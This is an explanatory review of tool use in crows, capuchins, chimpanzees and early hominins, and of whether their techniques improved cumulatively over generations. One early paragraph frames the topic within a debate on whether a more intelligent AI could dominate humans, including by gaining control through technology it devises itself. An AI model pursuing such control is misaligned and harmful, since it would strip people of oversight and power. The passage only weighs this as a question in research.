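# Tool use without cumulative improvement in animals and early hominins

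## The question and the terms it needs

Several kinds of animal make and use tools. Chimpanzees use stems to pull termites out of their mounds, capuchin monkeys crack nuts with stones, and New Caledonian crows shape twigs and leaves into probes. Hominins, the species on the human side of the split from the chimpanzee line, have flaked stone for about three million years. For over half of that time, some of them made handaxes, large stone tools flaked on both faces to give a long cutting edge. As far as researchers can tell, these technologies improved little or not at all from one generation to the next. Only one lineage of toolmakers came to dominate other species, and it did so long after its ancestors had become competent stoneworkers. The puzzle is why skill with tools so rarely built up over generations.

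Dominance means the ability of one species to prevail over others in the use of land, food and other resources across most habitats. A chimpanzee community that cracks nuts expertly in one forest has a useful skill but is not dominant in this sense. *What is cumulative cultural evolution?* (Mesoudi and Thornton, 2018) quotes the anthropologists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's observation that the brain that lets the !Kung live in the Kalahari also lets the Inuit live in the Arctic, with quite different knowledge and equipment, and that no other animal occupies a comparable range.

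The puzzle bears on a dispute about whether advanced AI endangers people. Some arguments that it does start from the premise that humans dominate other species because they are more intelligent, and infer that a system more intelligent than people could dominate them. A common reply is that human power comes from knowledge accumulated over many generations, which no individual mind could have produced alone. The disagreement is sharpest over an engineering-only route to power, in which an AI gains control through technology it devises itself, without persuading, recruiting or trading with people. Tool-using animals and early hominins are relevant because they seem to combine ingenuity with little accumulated knowledge.

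### Tool use and tool manufacture

*Impacted Bones* (Hurwitz, Almeida-Warren and colleagues, 2026) puts the known tool users at less than one per cent of species, including crows, parrots, otters, elephants and many primates. Biologists have never agreed on what counts as tool use. *Tool Use Beyond Humans* (Dani and Ramsey, 2025) cites a comparison of the best-regarded definitions that found no criterion common to all of them. Even the standard definition, by Robert Shumaker and colleagues, sorts some cases oddly. Under it, a macaque that holds an infant in front of itself to deter an attacker is using a tool, and hunting with a rifle is grouped with nest-building rather than with spear hunting.

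For this question, tool use can be defined simply as using a detached object to achieve a goal, and tool manufacture as altering an object before using it that way. A chimpanzee uses a tool when it picks up a stone and cracks a nut with it, and manufactures one when it strips the leaves from a stem before fishing for termites with it.

Neither term implies much about intelligence. Dani and Ramsey describe an experiment on woodpecker finches, a Galápagos species in which only some populations use tools. The experimenters gave four problems to tool-using finches, to finches of the same species that did not use tools, and to a related species that never uses them. They expected the tool users to do best, but the tool users did no better on the problems that tested physical understanding and excelled on only one task, which tested general learning. Other species do show a link between tool use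 and cognition, so this experiment does not settle the matter, but we can infer rather little about an animal's mind from tool use alone.

### Learning from others

Social learning is learning influenced by watching or interacting with another individual or its products. A tradition is a behaviour that a group shares and maintains by social learning, whether or not it improves. Whiten and Rutz (2025) use "culture" for all of a community's traditions, in animals as well as people, in *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture*. That usage took decades to be accepted. In 1952 the Japanese primatologist Kinji Imanishi kept the ordinary word *bunka* for human culture and used *karachua* for learned behaviour passed on within animal groups, as Hansen and Fuentes (2026) recount in *The evolution of the concepts of 'primate culture' in Western science*.

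A young ape that sees others feeding at a termite mound may learn where to go and what to pick up, then work out by trial and error how to handle the stem. Know-how copying is learning the form of the action or technique itself from others. In *Costs of Early Stone Toolmaking cannot Establish the Presence of Know-how Copying*, Tennie, Snyder and Planer (2025) argue that apes are prolific learners of where and what, and that a special propensity for copying know-how sets humans apart.

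Their argument depends on the idea of a latent solution, a behaviour that a naive individual of the species can work out without seeing it done. Seeing it done may still help. Tennie and his co-authors compare this to contagious laughter, in which one person's laugh sets off another's without teaching the second person how to laugh. Which behaviours are latent solutions depends on the species. They think *Sahelanthropus*, an ape-like hominin of about seven million years ago, could not have worked out how to make an early handaxe alone, but an individual *Homo erectus* perhaps could have.

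A tradition that consists wholly of latent solutions contains nothing that one of its members could not have invented alone, however many generations practise it. Researchers disagree about whether ape traditions are of this kind, and van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) describe the dispute in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. Some hold that apes reinvent their techniques, with hints from others about places and materials, while others hold that apes copy at least some know-how, so that their traditions could in principle grow beyond what one ape could invent alone.

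Transmission fidelity is the share of a skill that survives transfer from one individual to the next. Small differences in fidelity compound over repeated transfers. If every learner acquires 90 per cent of what the previous one knew and nobody adds anything, about 35 per cent is left after ten transfers, compared with 99 per cent if fidelity is 99.9 per cent. Animals can reach the higher figure. Whiten and Rutz cite a modelling study of house finch song that estimated a median fidelity above 99.9 per cent over 44 years. But high fidelity only preserves existing skills. If every learner copied perfectly and nobody tried anything new, the result would be stasis, a long period without lasting directional change.

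### Cumulative culture, loosely and strictly defined

Cumulative culture is the repeated improvement of socially learned behaviour over generations. The psychologist Michael Tomasello described the process in the 1990s. Someone invents a primitive version of an artefact or practice, a later user improves it, others adopt the improvement and perhaps keep it unchanged for many generations, and then someone improves it again. He compared this to a ratchet, a toothed device that turns only in one direction. The ratchet effect occurs when people keep an improvement long enough to build the next one on it.

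Mesoudi and Thornton turned Tomasello's account into four core criteria. A behaviour changes, usually because an individual has learned or invented something; others acquire the change by social learning; the changed behaviour performs better; and this sequence repeats, so performance keeps improving. Most animal traditions do not meet the last criterion. For example, meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, a food that experimenters introduced, but the habit does not change after that.

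Much human technology does more than satisfy these four criteria, and Mesoudi and Thornton list the additional features as extended criteria:

- Later steps depend on earlier ones, as calculus depends on arithmetic.
- One line of development branches into several, as when some hunters use bows and others spear-throwers.
- People combine elements from separate lines.
- A device made for one purpose acquires another. Shipbuilders, for example, hung rudders on iron hinges of a type first made for the doors of castles and cathedrals.
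- An invention creates a new problem worth solving, as the motor car did for makers of rubber tyres.

Boyd and Richerson proposed a different and much-quoted test, that cumulative culture produces behaviour no individual could invent alone. This is the strictest of the common definitions and the hardest to apply, because no experimenter can raise a person without culture and wait a lifetime to see what that person invents. Where researchers have tried to apply it to animals, the results have been negative. Schofield, McGrew and colleagues (2018), in *Cumulative culture in nonhumans*, report that an earlier survey, mostly of wild primates, required both a directional rise in complexity and a result beyond individual invention, and that no species in it met both criteria.

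Whether homing pigeons show cumulative culture depends on the definition. Takao Sasaki and Dora Biro let a single pigeon learn a route home over 12 flights, then flew it 12 times with a naive partner. They next replaced the more experienced bird with another naive one, and continued through five "generations". The chains ended with shorter routes than lone birds or fixed pairs that flew the same course repeatedly. Mesoudi and Thornton accept this as cumulative culture on all four core criteria. It fails the extended criteria because there is one trait, one measure of success and one best answer, the straight line home. The result is less certain under Boyd and Richerson's test. The chains beat the lone birds, but a single pigeon could plausibly find a straight route by itself. Later routes were also no harder to learn than earlier ones, whereas calculus is harder to learn than arithmetic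 and unlikely to be discovered unaided.

If one accepts the pigeon result, the claim that animals lack cumulative culture is false on the loose definition, but it remains largely unrefuted on the strict one. Mesoudi and Thornton argue that the core criteria cannot explain human dominance, because pigeons meet them and have nothing like it. They suspect that the extended criteria do explain it.

Morgan and Feldman (2024) conclude in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* that neither cumulative change nor high-fidelity transmission is unique to human culture, and that these are therefore unlikely to explain human dominance. Humpback whale songs, for example, spread between groups and grow more complex over time (ASU News, *What makes human culture unique?*, 2024). Morgan and Feldman think human culture is distinctive because it is open-ended, meaning that it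 can keep producing new kinds of trait with no known limit.

Derex (2021), in *Human cumulative culture and the exploitation of natural phenomena*, describes the limit on improvement more exactly. A population can get better at exploiting a fixed set of natural phenomena, or it can exploit more of them, and he attributes the diversity and complexity of human culture to the second. A thinner handaxe makes better use of the way stone fractures, while a bow also depends on the energy stored in bent wood. If Derex is right, improving handaxes for a very long time would not by itself have led to bows.

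### Four things that "improvement" can mean

Disputes about whether a technology improved often rest on different ideas of improvement. The most familiar kind is a learner's growing skill. Modern people can need a long time to learn to make a thin, symmetrical handaxe well, even with expert teaching, and they get visibly better as they practise. That skill is lost when the learner dies unless others acquire it, and the next novice may just make the same progress from the beginning.

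Efficiency means getting more for the same effort, such as a shorter flight home or more food in an hour. Complexity is harder to define. In *Complexity and technological evolution*, Vaesen and Houkes (2017) collected nine definitions, including the number of different parts in a tool, the number of tools in a kit and the difficulty of learning a technique. Some archaeologists count procedural units, the distinct steps in making a stone tool. A technology can be complex on one measure and simple on another. An automatic gearbox has more parts than a manual one but is simpler to operate. The one-piece wooden spears from Schöningen in Germany were fairly easy to make, but using them well took great skill and a close knowledge of the prey. Vaesen and Houkes concluded that the evidence then available could neither establish nor refute a general trend towards complexity, even in human technology.

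A population can also enlarge its repertoire, the number of different things its members know how to do. A group of chimpanzees that added nut-cracking to termite-fishing would have a larger repertoire without having improved either technique. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, take this wider view of the hominin record and follow the appearance of 103 cultural traits over 3.3 million years. An archaeologist who finds no increase in procedural units over a million years has found stasis in only one kind of complexity, since the same hominins could have learned to cook or to hunt larger animals during that time.

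### The hominins and their stone technologies

The human and chimpanzee lines separated between five and seven million years ago. The table lists the main stages since the first known stone tools, with the species that palaeoanthropologists usually place in each period. Knapping is shaping stone by striking flakes from it, and a core is the block being struck. The starting dates up to the Late Acheulean are close to Tennie and colleagues' dates, except for the Oldowan. They date it from 2.6 million years ago, but some archaeologists now date it earlier.

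| Beginning (years ago) | Stone technology | Hominins of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 million | Lomekwian: large cores struck against fixed anvils | *Australopithecus afarensis* and other small-brained, upright-walking species |
| 2.9 or 2.6 million | Oldowan: simple flakes and cores | Later australopiths, the heavy-jawed *Paranthropus*, early *Homo* such as *Homo habilis* |
| 1.8 million | Early Acheulean: the first handaxes | *Homo erectus*, with *Paranthropus* and *Homo habilis* still alive in Africa |
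| 700,000 | Late Acheulean: thinner, more symmetrical handaxes | *Homo heidelbergensis*; *Homo erectus* in Asia |
| 300,000 | Middle Stone Age and Middle Palaeolithic: flakes from carefully prepared cores, some mounted on handles | Early *Homo sapiens* in Africa, Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia |
| Within the last 100,000 | Weapons of several parts, such as the bow and arrow | *Homo sapiens*; the Neanderthals disappear about 40,000 years ago |

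The right-hand column lists the hominins alive at the time, who were not always the toolmakers. Hurwitz and colleagues point out that excavators rarely find stone tools together with hominin fossils still in place, so researchers mostly have to infer who made the tools.

### What each kind of evidence can reach

Observers in the field can follow a new behaviour as it spreads, but for an old one they have to infer social learning from differences between groups, a method that Whiten and Rutz say can miss real traditions and admit false ones. Experimenters can compare naive animals that have a demonstrator with others that have none, but their trials are short, and human volunteers have already had a lifetime of exposure to culture. Only excavation covers millions of years, but it recovers mostly stone. Hurwitz and colleagues date the oldest surviving plant tools to 430,000 years ago, so a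 long tradition of better digging sticks or carrying nets could have existed without leaving a trace. Mathematical models can identify conditions under which skill would accumulate, but testing whether those conditions ever held requires evidence from fieldwork, experiments or excavation.

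## Tools in the wild and how long animals have used them

### Hooked sticks

New Caledonian crows, which live only on a few islands in the South Pacific, are the only animals besides humans known to craft hooks. They use them to pull insect larvae and other small prey from holes in wood and vegetation. To make a hooked stick, a crow picks a suitable forked plant stem and bites through one branch just above the joint, leaving a short stub. It then bites through the stem just below the joint, which frees the other branch with the stub sticking out at one end. The crow removes any leaves and side shoots, holds the stick underfoot and whittles the stub into a pointed hook with its bill.

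Crows follow this sequence less rigidly than biologists thought when they had seen only 14 such tools being made, ten of them by the same two birds. In *Hook tool manufacture in New Caledonian crows*, Klump, Sugasawa and colleagues (2015) gave wild-caught crows forked stems and logs with meat hidden in drilled holes, and recorded 18 birds making 85 hooked tools. Sixteen of the birds sometimes pulled the wood apart instead of biting through it. A single pull could free a crude hooked tool, which some birds used without whittling it. Ten birds also bent the shaft into a curve, and at least twelve stripped bark from the hooked end. Both changes may help a crow see and steer the tip in a dark hole.

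Klump's team suggests that crows began with the single pull and later added careful cutting, bending and stripping, which would make hooked sticks a product of accumulation. But the evidence is variation among living birds, which cannot show in what order crows acquired the steps or whether they learned them from one another. One bird young enough to beg for food already made tools skilfully, and technique did not vary consistently with age. Both observations are equally consistent with an inherited disposition and with very early learning.

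James St Clair and his colleagues at the University of St Andrews found that crows extracted food several times faster with hooked tools than with straight twigs, the broadcaster VOA reported. The earliest barbed human tools archaeologists have found are only about 90,000 years old. So a species can have a type of tool that appeared late in the human record while sharing almost nothing else with human technology.

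### Pandanus tools and the case for accumulation

Crows also make tools from the barbed edges of pandanus (screw pine) leaves. To make a simple tool, the crow cuts into the edge of a leaf, tears along it and cuts again to free a strip of even width. Some crows make wide strips and others narrow ones. To make a stepped tool, the crow cuts and tears a short way, cuts further in from the edge, tears again, and may repeat this several times. The strip widens in steps from a fine tip to a broad end, which the crow holds in its bill. The broad end makes the tool stiff, and the barbs catch prey.

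When a New Caledonian crow cuts a tool from a pandanus leaf, it leaves a gap of the same shape. The gap lasts about four years, until the leaf decays, so researchers can measure thousands of tools without seeing a crow make one. Hunt and Gray (2003), in *Diversification and cumulative evolution in New Caledonian crow tool manufacture*, used these gaps to record the shapes of 5,550 tools from 21 sites. Crows in one area made all three designs, crows in a zone around it made two, and crows across the largest area made only one. Susan Milius, who reported the survey for *Science News*, noted that the most widespread design also seemed the most sophisticated.

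Hunt and Gray inferred that crows had developed the basic leaf tool once and then improved it, and that the better designs had spread outwards. Hunt argued that if crows in different places had invented the designs independently, the map should be a patchwork. The zones also did not match rainfall or other major ecological factors. Hunt and Uomini (2016), in *A complex adaptive system may be essential for cumulative modifications in tool design*, set out a likely sequence. Crows already rip strips from pandanus leaves to reach prey hidden at their base, and these strips look much like wide tools. A crow might have begun using such a strip as a probe, and later crows might have modified it into the stepped design. This would have been an improvement, because wide tools seem useful only in pandanus trees, whereas crows use stepped tools in trees generally.

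Their best argument is that at many sites crows make only stepped tools, in a standard local shape, and young crows there do not begin with simpler designs. A bird working out the technique for itself would be more likely to start with a plain strip. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in‐between*, a review of tool use, adds that young crows spend much time watching their parents use tools and need a year or more to make pandanus tools as well as adults do. Captive adults that were good with sticks but had never made pandanus tools did not make them when given pandanus leaves. This evidence makes it fairly likely that crows have to learn the stepped design.

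However, nobody has seen crows improve a design, as opposed to learning one. Hunt and Uomini accept that conclusive proof would require evidence that the inventor of the stepped tool already had experience with simpler ones. Alex Kacelnik, who studied the same species at Oxford, told Milius that the idea was plausible but that researchers still had to show that crows learn detailed techniques from each other. A crow might instead learn the shape from a discarded tool, or work out the cuts by itself after its parents had led it to the right trees.

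Other explanations could also fit the map. Christophe Boesch, a primatologist at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, suggested that crows in different places might need tools for different purposes. Hunt (2014), in *New Caledonian Crows' (Corvus moneduloides) Pandanus Tool Designs*, later found some support for a link between shape and use. He described oversized narrow tools that seemed suited to especially deep holes, and suggested that the shapes of all three designs might reflect their ecological function. Hunt took this as evidence that crows had diversified an older design to meet new needs, but it supports Boesch's suggestion equally well, since crows could have met each need separately.

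Genetic differences are harder to rule out than rainfall as an explanation for where different tool designs occur. Abdelkrim, Hunt and colleagues (2012), in *Population Genetic Structure and Colonisation History of the Tool-Using New Caledonian Crow*, compared DNA from crows across the main island and found that populations differed more the further apart they lived. Crows mostly interbreed over short distances. Young crows also develop their tool skills mainly in the company of their parents, so a technique that spread by learning would tend to spread along with the genes of the birds that knew it. There is no evidence that crows inherit a specific disposition to make pandanus tools, but a map of tool designs is not enough to rule one out.

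Even if Hunt and Gray are right, their account contains perhaps two or three improvements, from ripped strip to plain tool to stepped tool, and the design at a given site can stay the same for decades. This would be the best case of accumulation in any bird's tools, but it would still be far from a process in which each improvement regularly leads to another.

### Hammers, anvils and sets of tools

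Bearded capuchins are small South American monkeys that crack nuts by placing them on a hard surface and pounding them with a stone. For *Stone Anvil Damage by Wild Bearded Capuchins (Sapajus libidinosus) during Pounding Tool Use*, Haslam, Cardoso and colleagues (2014) gave monkeys at a field site in Piauí, Brazil, an undamaged sandstone anvil and recorded the damage. The monkeys needed about four strikes per nut and wore a new pit into the anvil for roughly every ten nuts they cracked. *Stone tools differences across three capuchin monkey populations* reports that stone tools weighed an average of 1,672 grams at a savannah site where the monkeys crack very hard palm nuts. It attributes only some of the differences between the three populations to the availability of stone and food, and others to local tradition.

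Capuchins in Serra da Capivara National Park, in north-eastern Brazil, use stones in more ways than any other living animal except humans. They crack nuts, crush seeds, open fruit and pound other stones with them, and use them in sexual displays. They also dig with stones to reach tubers, roots and trapdoor spiders. Falótico, Siqueira and Ottoni (2017), in *Digging up food*, found that the monkeys dug with stones more often when plant food was plentiful, so hunger alone does not seem to drive the habit.

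Chimpanzees in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast crack nuts with stones or pieces of wood and sometimes use a second tool to get out the remaining kernel. *Why do wild chimpanzees possess large tool kits?*, an account of work by the Taï Chimpanzee Project, describes an adult called Xela using a large stone to crack a panda nut, one of the hardest nuts in Africa, on a tree root. She then broke off a stick and scooped out the bits left in the shell. Her granddaughter Xian, not quite four years old, watched her, picked up an empty shell, made her own stick tool and pushed it in.

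The most elaborate chimpanzee techniques use several kinds of tool in a fixed order. Some chimpanzees in the Congo region eat termites from underground nests that they cannot reach by hand. The University of Zurich's *“Genetic Time Machine” Reveals Complex Chimpanzee Cultures* (2024) gives the steps:

1. The chimpanzee pushes a strong stick into hard soil until it has made a tunnel down to the nest.
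2. It pulls a long plant stem through its teeth to fray the end into a brush.
3. It presses the brush into a point, so that the stem will go down the tunnel, and threads it into the nest.
4. Termites bite the probe to defend the nest, and the chimpanzee pulls it out and eats them.

Neither tool is much use here without the other. The chimpanzee needs the strong stick first to get through the hard soil, and then the probe to bring up termites. A chimpanzee that had learned only to fish at an open mound would have to add the puncturing stick, and could not arrive at it by gradually improving the probe.

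Chimpanzee mothers seem to give more help where the task is harder. In 2019 Stephanie Musgrave and colleagues compared chimpanzees in the Goualougo Triangle, in the Republic of Congo, with those at Gombe in Tanzania, where termite fishing takes only one kind of tool. Tools passed between chimpanzees three times as often at Goualougo, according to Washington University in St. Louis' *Chimpanzees more likely to share tools, teach skills when task is complex*. The young begged for tools about equally at both sites. Goualougo mothers most often responded by handing one over, while Gombe mothers mostly refused and never actively gave one. Musgrave's team regards these transfers as a form of teaching. If so, the mothers teach by providing equipment. A finished probe lets a young chimpanzee practise on termites sooner, but it still has to learn how to make the brush.

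### Excavated stones

Stone tools let researchers study how long animals have used tools. Mercader, Barton and colleagues (2007), in *4,300-Year-old chimpanzee sites and the origins of percussive stone technology*, described stones from three sites in Ivory Coast, most of them from Noulo. They dated the finds from burned wood in the soil. The stones had wear typical of nut smashing and starch grains from local nuts, according to the Max Planck Society's *The Chimpanzee Stone Age* (2007). To check their judgement, Mercader and two co-authors examined 90 stones without knowing where each came from, Science News' *Chimpanzee Stone Age* reported. The set included stones from the West African sites and from elsewhere, including a human settlement in Canada.

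The stones are older than settled farming villages in that part of the forest, so chimpanzees did not learn nut-cracking from farmers. Mercader and colleagues left open whether chimpanzees invented the practice independently, imitated it, or inherited it from an ancestor they share with humans. Mercader favoured inheritance from a common ancestor about six million years ago. If he is right, chimpanzees have kept roughly the same technique for longer than hominins have flaked stone, but a 4,300-year-old site cannot show that. Later work on excavated chimpanzee sites has found no change in what the tools were used for, but there are only a few old sites, and techniques could have appeared and disappeared in the gaps between them and the present.

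A capuchin site in Serra da Capivara comes closer to a sequence. *Three thousand years of wild capuchin stone tool use* (Falótico, Proffitt and colleagues, 2019) reports an excavation of 67 square metres of ground where capuchins still crack cashew nuts. The team recovered 122 stones with clear signs of use, accepting a stone only if all six analysts agreed on it. Radiocarbon dates divided the finds into four periods.

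| Years ago (approximate) | Stones | Likely food |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 to 2,400 | Small, light hammers, battered on many surfaces; no large anvils | Small foods that break easily, such as seeds |
| 640 to 565 | Hammers not clearly different in size from earlier or later ones; similar battering, more anvils | Still mainly small foods |
| 260 to 30 | The largest hammers; many large anvils and pieces of anvil | Harder foods than cashews |
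| Recent | Medium-sized hammers with cashew residue; roots and branches as anvils | Cashew nuts |

The tools changed, and Falótico and colleagues present this as the first example of long-term variation in tool use outside the human lineage. The hammers became larger and then smaller again, but they did not improve. Throughout the sequence the monkeys pounded food with unmodified stones. Living capuchins choose heavier stones for harder foods, and the excavated stones follow the same rule. Because present-day capuchins in the park choose light or heavy stones according to the task, the larger stones do not show that later monkeys could do something their ancestors could not.

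The excavators could not tell why the food changed. Groups with different habits may have used the site at different times, or one group may have changed its habits. Cashew trees may also have been absent for a while. Archaeology's *3,000 Years of Capuchin Monkeys’ Tool Use Studied* (2019) reports that Proffitt considered a change in local vegetation the likely cause. If he is right, the monkeys adapted an old technique to whatever grew nearby, which requires flexibility but not accumulated knowledge.

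Three thousand years is about 450 capuchin generations. At 25 years per generation, 450 human generations would span roughly 11,000 years, about the time since people began farming. The comparison is rough, because the evidence comes from one site and has a gap of some 1,800 years between its two oldest periods. But if capuchins had been steadily improving their stone tools, even slowly, we would expect some sign of it over so many generations.

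Pounding also produces sharp flakes. Most of the flaked hammerstones at the capuchin site came from the oldest layer, where the monkeys were probably hitting the anvil as well as the small foods on it. Capuchins in the park also break stones when they pound one against another, and long-tailed macaques in Thailand knock off flakes while cracking oil-palm nuts. Some of these flakes are sharp enough to cut, but the monkeys do not use them. Oldowan toolmakers struck flakes like these deliberately, as their main product.

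An animal can therefore repeatedly produce the material for a new technology without using it. The monkeys may have little to cut, since nuts do not need slicing and a flake is only valuable to an animal that has a carcass or a tough plant to deal with. The flakes fit Derex's distinction between exploiting a familiar phenomenon better and exploiting a new one, because the monkeys use the force of a falling stone very well but have not begun to use the edge that the same blow sometimes creates.

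### Chimpanzee toolsets and female migration

A puncturing stick rots, so excavation cannot show when chimpanzees first used one. Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues (2024) looked for the tool's history in chimpanzee DNA instead. They collected genetic evidence of past links between populations at 35 study sites across Africa, and reports of feeding behaviours that earlier researchers had identified as cultural. They sorted the behaviours by whether they need no tool, a simple tool (such as a leaf sponge for drinking from a tree hole), or a toolset.

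Female chimpanzees usually leave their birth community when they mature, while males stay. The females take their genes to their new community and may take their skills as well. If a technique is easy to invent, unrelated communities should invent it repeatedly, regardless of migration, but a technique that is hard to invent should be shared mostly by communities that migration once connected. Gunasekaram's team found that toolsets were the behaviours most strongly linked across populations that now live far apart.

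The researchers also looked at cases where one site had a toolset and another had a simpler version, usually one component of the toolset. The genetic markers indicated that females had once moved between such sites. The team inferred that chimpanzees had built the toolsets by adding to or modifying simpler techniques. Andrea Migliano, the paper's corresponding author, described this to the University of Zurich as cumulative culture at an early stage.

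This is probably the best evidence so far that wild chimpanzees accumulate techniques, though it supports transmission better than improvement. Shared genes and similar forests could make two populations behave alike, but it is less obvious why the similarity would be strongest for toolsets. Transmission explains this directly, because a rarely invented technique has to spread between communities. The evidence for improvement is more ambiguous because genetic links do not show which technique came first. A community might have added a puncturing stick to an old fishing technique, or a daughter community might have kept fishing but stopped using the stick. Either history would leave a toolset at one site, a component of it at the other and a genetic link between them.

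If the researchers have the order right, the toolsets meet the loose definition of cumulative culture in a modest way, because chimpanzees added a tool to a technique, the addition let them reach food they otherwise couldn't, and others continued the practice. A toolset of two implements reflects one such addition, or a few if one counts the brush tip and the choice of plant. Whether the toolsets also meet the strict definition depends on whether a single chimpanzee could invent the whole sequence, which cannot be determined from a map of 35 sites.

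### What young chimpanzees invent and watch

A shortage of new ideas could also prevent improvements from accumulating. Bădescu, McKerracher and colleagues looked for new behaviour among young chimpanzees in the Ngogo community in Uganda (*Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees reveals developmental pathways to innovation*, 2025). Over 15 months, Bădescu recorded 67 episodes in which 36 infants and juveniles used objects. About half of these were unlike anything Ngogo adults normally did. Most seemed to achieve nothing. Two infants, for example, modified sticks and dipped them in water, apparently to drink, but the sticks brought up no water.

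Three behaviours looked like real innovations. A one-year-old female carried a piece of tree stump around for hours as a mother carries an infant. A one-year-old male used leaf-clipping to ask his mother to carry him, and she did. Adult males mostly use this signal to invite females to mate. A six-year-old female soaked up water with a clump of moss. This improved on the leaf sponges that adults at Ngogo make, because moss holds more water and needs less preparation.

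As far as the researchers could tell, none of the three spread. At Sonso, a community in Uganda's Budongo Forest, moss-sponging did spread after the dominant male began it. Bădescu and colleagues suggest that chimpanzees may take little notice of a low-ranking juvenile, and that adults may prefer techniques they already know. One case at each site is not enough to test either explanation, and at Ngogo the behaviour could have spread after the observers left. But the comparison does show that a useful improvement can fail to spread in one community and catch on in another.

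Young chimpanzees often watch others. Nora Slania and colleagues followed 28 chimpanzees at Budongo for over two years and recorded peering, or watching another animal closely at short range. According to the Max Planck Society's *Overlooked breadth of chimpanzee culture*, they saw 366 instances in more than 1,000 hours, directed at 69 behaviours. About 60 per cent of these behaviours concerned finding, preparing or eating food. Earlier researchers had recognised only two of the 69 as cultural, and had listed 39 cultural behaviours for all chimpanzees.

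The Taï researchers found a similar pattern in more than 35 chimpanzees aged up to ten. *Why do wild chimpanzees possess large tool kits?* reports that the young watched others in over 50 contexts and were especially interested in foods they could not yet process. They relied heavily on their mothers for difficult tasks but also watched other tolerant, older animals, and this continued for at least their first ten years.

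Both studies indicate that chimpanzees probably learn far more from each other than tool use, but neither could measure what a chimpanzee gained by watching. Slania's team had no direct test of whether peering caused learning, although the young peered most when they had skills to acquire and chose experienced animals to watch. An infant that peers at its mother eating a fruit may learn only that the fruit is edible. A community could pass on a large repertoire of sixty-nine such behaviours for centuries without improving any of them.

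### Why field observation cannot settle the matter

Researchers who infer traditions from differences between groups first try to rule out genetic and ecological explanations. Whiten and Rutz trace the method's errors to that step. Traditions often suit their environment, as Arctic hunting gear does, so excluding every behaviour that matches the environment will exclude real traditions. Animals in similar surroundings may also discover the same technique individually, and a researcher who overlooks the relevant feature of those surroundings will mistake the technique for a tradition.

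Chimpanzees' use of sticks to dip for ants was once a standard example of culture. Klump and colleagues recount that later work found ecology explained much of the difference between populations, although further studies complicated that explanation. In their second experiment, they gave seven crows stems ranging from green and flexible to woody and rigid, and the birds made fewer hooked tools from stems at either extreme. Crows in two valleys might therefore make different tools because different plants grow in each valley, rather than because their cultures differ.

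Better measurements can rule out some explanations for differences in tool use. Boesch and colleagues compared how chimpanzees at six sites in Central Africa fished for underground termites. They found that the depth and structure of the nests did not explain the differences in technique, which they attributed to culture. But no study can measure every feature of the environment that might matter. Genetic, environmental and cultural differences also tend to occur together. A female chimpanzee that moves to a neighbouring community brings her genes and habits to a forest much like the one she left, so all three explanations would predict the same geographic pattern.

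Field studies have also been too short to reliably detect slow improvement. Jane Goodall began watching the Gombe chimpanzees in the 1960s, and researchers have studied those at Taï for over 45 years, but chimpanzees breed so slowly that this covers only two or three generations. If a community had improved its termite tools once every thousand years, field studies would probably have missed it. Excavation could cover that span, but mainly for stone tools. The apparent lack of progress in animals is therefore best documented for stone hammers, which leave little room for improvement as long as their users only want to open nuts. It is hardly documented for plant tools, which include the most elaborate tools animals make.

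## Experiments on what animals can invent and what they can copy

Researchers can control which tools a captive animal sees and whom it watches, at least from the day it arrives. They can therefore test separately whether it can solve a mechanical problem alone and whether it can learn a solution from another animal. These abilities are hard to tell apart in the wild, and a technology could fail to accumulate improvements because its users lack either one.

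### Hooks made from wire

*Shaping of Hooks in New Caledonian Crows* (Weir, Chappell and Kacelnik, 2002) reports a famous, unplanned case of animal toolmaking. In the experiment, two captive crows had to choose between a hooked and a straight wire to lift a small bucket of food out of a vertical pipe. On the fifth trial, the male took the hooked wire away, and the female, Betty, bent the straight wire into a hook and pulled up the bucket.

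The researchers then supplied only straight wire. A bird got the food in ten trials, nine times when Betty bent the wire and used it, and once when the male used a straight wire. This count overstates the birds' success because it excludes seven trials in which a bird dropped the wire into the pipe, beyond reach. Betty usually tried the straight wire first. She then wedged one end in sticky tape or held it in her feet, and pulled the other end sideways with her beak. She had used ready-made wire hooks but had never seen anyone make one, and in the laboratory she had handled bendable material for only an hour, a year earlier. The male saw her bending wire and stole the food from her three times, but he never bent any himself.

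Betty had hatched in the wild, however, and nobody knew then that wild crows bend their tools. In *Tool bending in New Caledonian crows*, Rutz, Sugasawa and colleagues (2016) pointed to the bent shafts in Klump's hook-making experiment, where one wild-caught crow had wedged its stick upright in a hole and pulled it sideways, as Betty had done with her wire. Crows have to bend a springy twig well past the shape they want, and the same vigorous pull produces a sharp hook in soft wire. Betty may therefore have applied a familiar routine to a new material. Rutz's team suggested a control missing from the original experiment, a task in which she did not need to bend the wire. If she had bent it anyway, the hooks would be weak evidence of understanding.

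A follow-up experiment supports a more generous view of Betty's abilities. Weir and Kacelnik (2006), in *A New Caledonian crow (Corvus moneduloides) creatively re-designs tools*, gave her aluminium strips, some of which she had to bend and others straighten to make them work. She straightened the strip appropriately on four of five trials, which a fixed habit of bending things would not explain. But Betty was only one bird, and she developed her methods over many trials. Rutz and colleagues think the best evidence for spontaneous hook-making now comes from captive rooks, which also made hooks from wire and are not known to use foraging tools in the wild.

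Human children find hook-bending surprisingly hard. *Can hook-bending be let off the hook?*, a study of cockatoos, cites experiments in which children failed the task up to the age of five and most did not succeed until they were eight. The task is a poor guide to which species will build up a technology, since a crow can pass it when four-year-old children fail.

### Tools assembled from parts

Joining parts is harder to explain as a habit from the wild, because no one has seen wild crows do it. von Bayern, Danel and colleagues (2018), in *Compound tool construction by New Caledonian crows*, showed eight wild-caught crows a piece of food on a track inside a transparent box. All eight pushed it out with a long rod. The researchers then replaced the rods with hollow syringe barrels and thinner solid pieces, each too short to reach the food. After handling the parts for less than six minutes,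 four crows pushed a thin piece into a hollow one and used the combined piece as a pole. They did the same with drinking straws and pipe cleaners. The other four kept poking at the food with pieces that were too short.

The successful crows joined pieces mainly to get food that a single piece could not reach. They started with a joined tool in 79 per cent of trials when they needed one, compared with 29 per cent when a single piece was long enough. The difference was statistically significant for only two of the four birds. In the last test, the pieces were so short that a crow needed at least three. One bird, Mango, made tools of three and four pieces, while two others never tried to add a third.

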